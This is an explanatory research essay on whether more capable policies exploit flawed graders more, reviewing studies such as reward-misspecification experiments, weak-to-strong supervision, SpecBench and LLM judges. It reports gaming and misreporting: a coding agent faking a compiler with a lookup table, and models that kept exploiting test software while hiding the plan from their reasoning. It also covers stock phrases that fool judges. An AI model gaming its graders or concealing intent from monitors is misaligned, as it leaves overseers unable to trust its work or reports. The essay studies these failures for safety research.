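A larger policy may be better at representing the grader's error pattern, so that it can tell where a flaw applies, and it may produce the flaw's trigger more reliably. Both abilities raise the reward it can get from the flaw. A larger policy may also be better at the task itself, which lowers the advantage of using the flaw because honest answers then earn the same reward.

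Suppose a flaw exists on a share s of prompts, and the trigger always earns full reward there. The policy answers a share a of prompts correctly without it. Let h be the share of the flawed prompts on which the policy recognises the flaw and carries out the exploit. If it never uses the trigger elsewhere, exploiting the flaw raises its mean reward by

h × s × (1 − a)

The table applies this to four invented policies, with the flaw on 10% of prompts.

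| Policy | Exploits the flaw where it exists (h) | Correct without it (a) | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20% | 0.008 |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 0.040 |
| Large, same problems | 100% | 95% | 0.005 |
| Large, harder problems | 100% | 50% | 0.050 |

On a fixed set of problems, the incentive to exploit can therefore rise with policy size and then fall. If developers give larger policies harder problems, the incentive may keep rising. If the grader adds a bonus for the exploit on top of the quality score, as in CHERRL, doing the task well doesn't reduce the incentive. We can't tell from theory alone whether a larger policy will exploit a given grader more.

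The imagined grader's expert-gap flaw involves all three capacities. A policy needs some skill to write an argument with a single subtle fault, and more skill to write one with none. Exploitation could peak between those two skill levels.

### Whether modelling the evaluator is simpler than being right

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes a well-known argument about policy capacity. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond, and a network that learns to answer questions about what the system knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers by watching camera footage. At least two rules fit those answers. The network could report what the system knows or predict what a person watching the footage would say. Both rules give the same answer whenever the person is right, but they give different answers if a thief has put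 a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

If the training data can't separate reporting what the system knows from predicting the evaluator's judgement, the network may learn whichever rule is simpler for it. Reporting what the system knows requires translating its internal representation into human terms, and the translation may get longer as that representation becomes less like ours. Predicting the evaluator requires a model of human judgement, which doesn't get more complicated as the system improves. Modelling the evaluator might therefore be the simpler rule for a sufficiently advanced system. A language model trained on human writing already has much of what it needs to model human judgement.

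One reply is that a penalty on computation might favour honest reporting, because a network that already represents the answer can report it without also simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues object that translating from a very complicated system could take more computation than simulating a person.

Another reply is that the truth may be easy to extract from a capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a pretrained model should already represent many of the concepts people want it to use. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Training then only has to bring out this information, which could be easier than teaching the model a supervisor's mistakes. The paper also cites Wentworth's hypothesis that networks tend to form "natural abstractions",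 which would make such concepts easier to extract.

Neither side of this argument applies directly to a flawed grader. In the diamond example, people may label every training case correctly, so only simplicity decides between the rules. When a grader makes mistakes on the training prompts, a policy that models those mistakes earns more reward than one that answers correctly, so answering correctly has to be enough easier to learn to outweigh the lost reward. The policy also doesn't have to use one rule for everything. The arithmetic policies that exploited "Certainly" still did their sums and just added the word. A policy needs to learn only where the grader goes wrong, which may be far simpler than learning all of the grader's judgement.

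### Larger networks that exploited more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small control networks in four simulated environments. They built nine proxy rewards that each differed from the true reward in a known way, and varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Proxy rewards | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change in behaviour |
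|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward measured average commuting time, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which left its passengers stuck but kept the more numerous motorway cars moving fast. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, where behaviour changes qualitatively beyond a certain network size and the true reward drops sharply. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of the drop.

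This case does not fit well with a simple version of the shortcut prediction. Stopping a car is a very simple action, yet the smaller networks learned to merge instead. The benefit of stopping may have been harder to learn because it appears in the speeds of other cars. In the epidemic task, the larger network behaved in a more elaborate way, tightening social distancing before hospitals showed signs of strain. This served health and the economy but ignored the political cost that the true reward included.

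Pan and colleagues also varied capability without changing network size. In an Atari task, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic task. In both the traffic and epidemic tasks, the more capable policies settled on different behaviour that earned little or no extra proxy reward, so it isn't clear that they exploited the flaw more.

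Riverraid is a counterexample. Pan and colleagues rewarded policies for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. This is an effect of the third capacity, since skill served both the proxy and the true goal. Even so, some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it survived without playing.

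In the insulin case, the proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured expected cost. Larger networks lowered the risk but used enough extra insulin to make treatment more expensive. Many patients would prefer that result, so the case depends on a debatable choice of true reward.

These experiments give causal evidence that greater capability can increase exploitation, sometimes suddenly. But the networks were tiny and learned each task from scratch. Such a network may lack any useful representation of its situation, whereas even a small language model can already write long answers, flattery and stock phrases.

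### A policy five times larger with the same gap

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared language-model policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then trained each policy against a proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

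Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes, using proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. With both proxies, the larger policy started with a higher gold score and improved less. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which shows how far the policy exploited the proxy, was almost the same for both policies, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from their starting points.

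They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They suggest that a larger policy may mainly model its human-written training examples more accurately, which wouldn't increase the pressure on the reward model. Another possibility is that both policies could already produce the outputs that trigger the flaw. They mention that policies in related experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. If a policy with 1.2 billion parameters can already write at length, one five times larger may be no better at exploiting a preference for long answers.

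Gao and colleagues point out that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also say their models were too weak to manipulate a grader actively, and that more capable policies might break the pattern. An equal gap between proxy and gold scores also doesn't mean the two policies exploited the same flaws. Because the proxy learned from the gold model, any error they share raises both scores and doesn't appear in the gap.

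The results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues if the effect of policy size can vary between settings. In the traffic task, the larger policy seems to have been able to learn behaviour that the smaller one could not. In the experiments with reward models, the smaller policy may already have been able to learn the behaviour that scored well.

### Strong students that copied fewer mistakes

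Burns and colleagues studied a supervised version of the mismatch. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The larger model therefore learned from labels that included the smaller model's mistakes. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences.

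They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model.

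Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because larger students have more capacity to fit any labels, and copying a mistake lowers the training loss. They suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit, at least with limited data. A small model makes mistakes partly because it doesn't understand the question, and those mistakes may have no pattern that a student that does understand it can learn.

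More training weakened this resistance. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but identifying the peak requires correct labels. The students apparently learned the task first and some of the supervisor's errors later, much as networks learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions.

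To find out how much the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on science questions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that one language model computes for each question. The supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's verdicts by ignoring the remaining features. In a second version, they took correct labels and flipped some at random, so that the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's but the errors had no pattern.

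The student barely outperformed a supervisor it could simulate, but it was much more accurate than its training labels when their errors were random. Burns and colleagues then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flipping. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as one would expect.

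Further experiments held the error rate fixed but changed which questions the supervisor got wrong. When all the errors fell on the longest questions, students quickly learned to get those wrong too. Length is an easy feature for a network to detect. In the most extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to each question, in a sentence that began "I think this is". Students could then copy the verdict without understanding the supervisor, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that encourages confident predictions, even against the supervisor, had produced a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it produced only 0.046 when the question included the verdict.

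Large students ignored errors that were hard for them to represent and learned errors that were easy, so they were not generally immune to bad supervision even though they copied fewer errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes.

The students saw the supervisor's wrong labels without first having to write anything that triggered them, so the experiments provide evidence about whether a model can represent errors but little evidence about whether it can produce the triggers.

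### Coding agents with smaller gaps

More recently, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 whole programs to write, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, most of which checked a single feature. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

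All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test pass rates, because they passed more of the hidden tests, but no model's gap reached zero. The trend has exceptions, or at least depends on the set-up. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods tested.

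The gap measures incomplete work as well as exploitation. In a typical failure on a database task, an agent wrote separate code for each kind of query, and the code broke when a hidden test combined them. It passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate. A weak agent can have a large gap just because combinations are harder than single features. When stronger agents have smaller gaps, the most likely reason is that they are better at the task.

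Deliberate exploits were rare, but one required considerable ability. A Codex agent using an OpenAI model was asked to build a compiler, and it wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up the answers in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept this version because it scored higher. A weaker agent might not have thought of the table, and an agent that could write a complete compiler wouldn't have needed it. This agent was in the middle of the range in the calculation above, where a policy can exploit the grader but can't yet do the task.

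Zhao and colleagues compared finished models and did no training themselves. The models differ in their data, in how much reinforcement learning they had and in what their developers did to discourage cheating. A company may have trained its best model to avoid exactly these exploits. The study shows that stronger products can have smaller gaps, but not how one policy's gap changes if its developer makes the policy larger and trains it with the same flawed grader.

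Zhao and colleagues cite a contrary result from Thaman's benchmark of exploits by tool-using agents, in which reinforcement learning after pretraining raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. General capability and training on reward often increase together from one model to the next, but they may have opposite effects on exploitation.

### Larger graders and graders that reason

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, changing the grader mattered much more than changing the policy. They found that the gold score during reinforcement learning follows

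R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they began. The first term is the gain from training, and the second is the growing loss as the policy exploits the proxy. Across proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, α could stay the same, while β fell as the proxy got larger.

The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the peak is 1.36, at d = 2.7. If a larger grader lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, at d = 4.5. The policy can then train for longer before the grader's flaws outweigh the improvement, and it ends up better. A policy five times larger showed no such effect, so the ratio of policy size to grader size is not enough alone to predict exploitation.

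Size is a less reliable guide when language models act as judges. A survey by Gupta and Joshi cites results from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which tested how often several judges approved single symbols or stock opening phrases. Llama-3-70B approved them in 80.6% of cases on average and Qwen2.5-72B in 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. The two open models had these high rates despite having at least 70 billion parameters, and the survey concludes that larger judges aren't consistently safer.

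One training comparison in the survey did favour the larger grader. Plesner and colleagues used model-based verifiers with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Training with the smaller verifier levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the larger.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study of medical questions, the share of undeserved credit grew during training when a weak judge applied a list of criteria, but showed no such trend with a strong judge. Other judges, which didn't use the list, still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A more capable judge applies the criteria more accurately, but that doesn't help if the criteria omit something important.

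Having a judge reason before it scores seems to change which flaws remain. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments in which Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against reasoning and non-reasoning judges. Policies hacked the non-reasoning judges at every size tested. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned outputs that also fooled the gold judge, a more trusted model that scored the outputs independently. Reasoning may have removed the flaws that were easy to trigger and left those that a stronger judge shares. If so, a small gap between the training judge's scores and the gold judge's is weak evidence that a policy is honest, because both judges may be making the same mistakes.

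A grader can also become less accurate without changing, because wrong answers look more like right ones as the policy improves. The survey reports a test, outside reinforcement learning, in which verifiers without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. An audit of the starting policy's outputs could therefore greatly underestimate the grader's false-positive rate on a much-improved policy's outputs.

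### Mistakes that the policy and the judge share

If a policy and its judge tend to make the same mistakes, the policy may earn reward for errors that it never set out to exploit. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of such overlap. Raw agreement is misleading, since two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

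similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Suppose a policy and a judge each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68%, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they instead agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 12%. A judge that relies on its own answers would then approve 60% of the policy's wrong answers instead of 20%. The judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, so an audit on answers from other models might not reveal the difference.

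Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%. Differences in accuracy explain part of the overall pattern, but with accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

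They also repeated the weak-supervisor experiment with 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors. This agrees with the contrast between random and simulatable errors. If the supervisor's mistakes are unlike the student's own, the student can use its other knowledge to correct them.

Developers can't count on larger models to make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues report that the mistakes of leading language models became more similar as the models became more capable. Adding judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Kohli in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones because their errors overlapped.

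None of this shows that a policy learns to exploit the errors it shares with the judge. If those errors differ from question to question, a reward for one gives the policy nothing to reuse on the next, as with the weak programming tests. The danger is greater if the two share a general preference, such as for a confident style or a certain kind of incomplete argument, because the policy already writes that way often and can do so on any prompt. That would make the expert-gap flaw much easier to learn from a judge in the policy's own model family.

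### Policies that work out how they are graded

Policies are slow to learn rare triggers by sampling, but a policy that reasons may instead infer what the grader checks. The agent that built the table of compiler outputs did so within a single task. The survey also reports that models in Helff and colleagues' study of label lists used the shortcut more when they put more effort into reasoning.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes reasoning models that learned during training to exploit the software that tested their code. This behaviour carried over to other kinds of task. The models often stated their plan in their written reasoning before carrying it out. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, a model could keep exploiting the tests without stating its intention. Explicit reasoning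 may therefore help a policy find a flaw, but the policy may not need to write out that reasoning once it has learned to exploit the flaw.

A flaw that a policy deduces can have a much more complicated trigger than one it must find by chance. For example, a policy that knows only its rewards can't exploit the imagined grader's arbitrary set of passing texts, because those texts have nothing in common. But if the policy can read and run the checksum rule, it can reword a bad answer until one version passes. Since one text in 20 passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 rewordings will pass, and a 92% chance with 50. Each passing text is still arbitrary, but the procedure is the same for every question, so reward can reinforce it.

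Simplicity still matters here, but it now applies to the procedure, which must be simple enough to carry out reliably and general enough to reuse. The policy also needs the right information. If it can't see the rule or run code, it can't work out which texts have the right checksum, however carefully it reasons. Even a policy that knows about a flaw may gain little from using it. The off-by-one flaw in the mathematics checker, for example, would help only a policy whose answers were already almost right.

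An experiment could separate the effect of deduction from that of sampling. Researchers could plant the checksum flaw and train four copies of one policy, varying whether each has access to the rule and whether it has room to reason before answering. All four would initially produce passing bad answers at the same rate. If only the copy with both the rule and room to reason learned to exploit the flaw, then the trigger's frequency and simplicity, measured from the starting policy's outputs, would not have predicted the difference.
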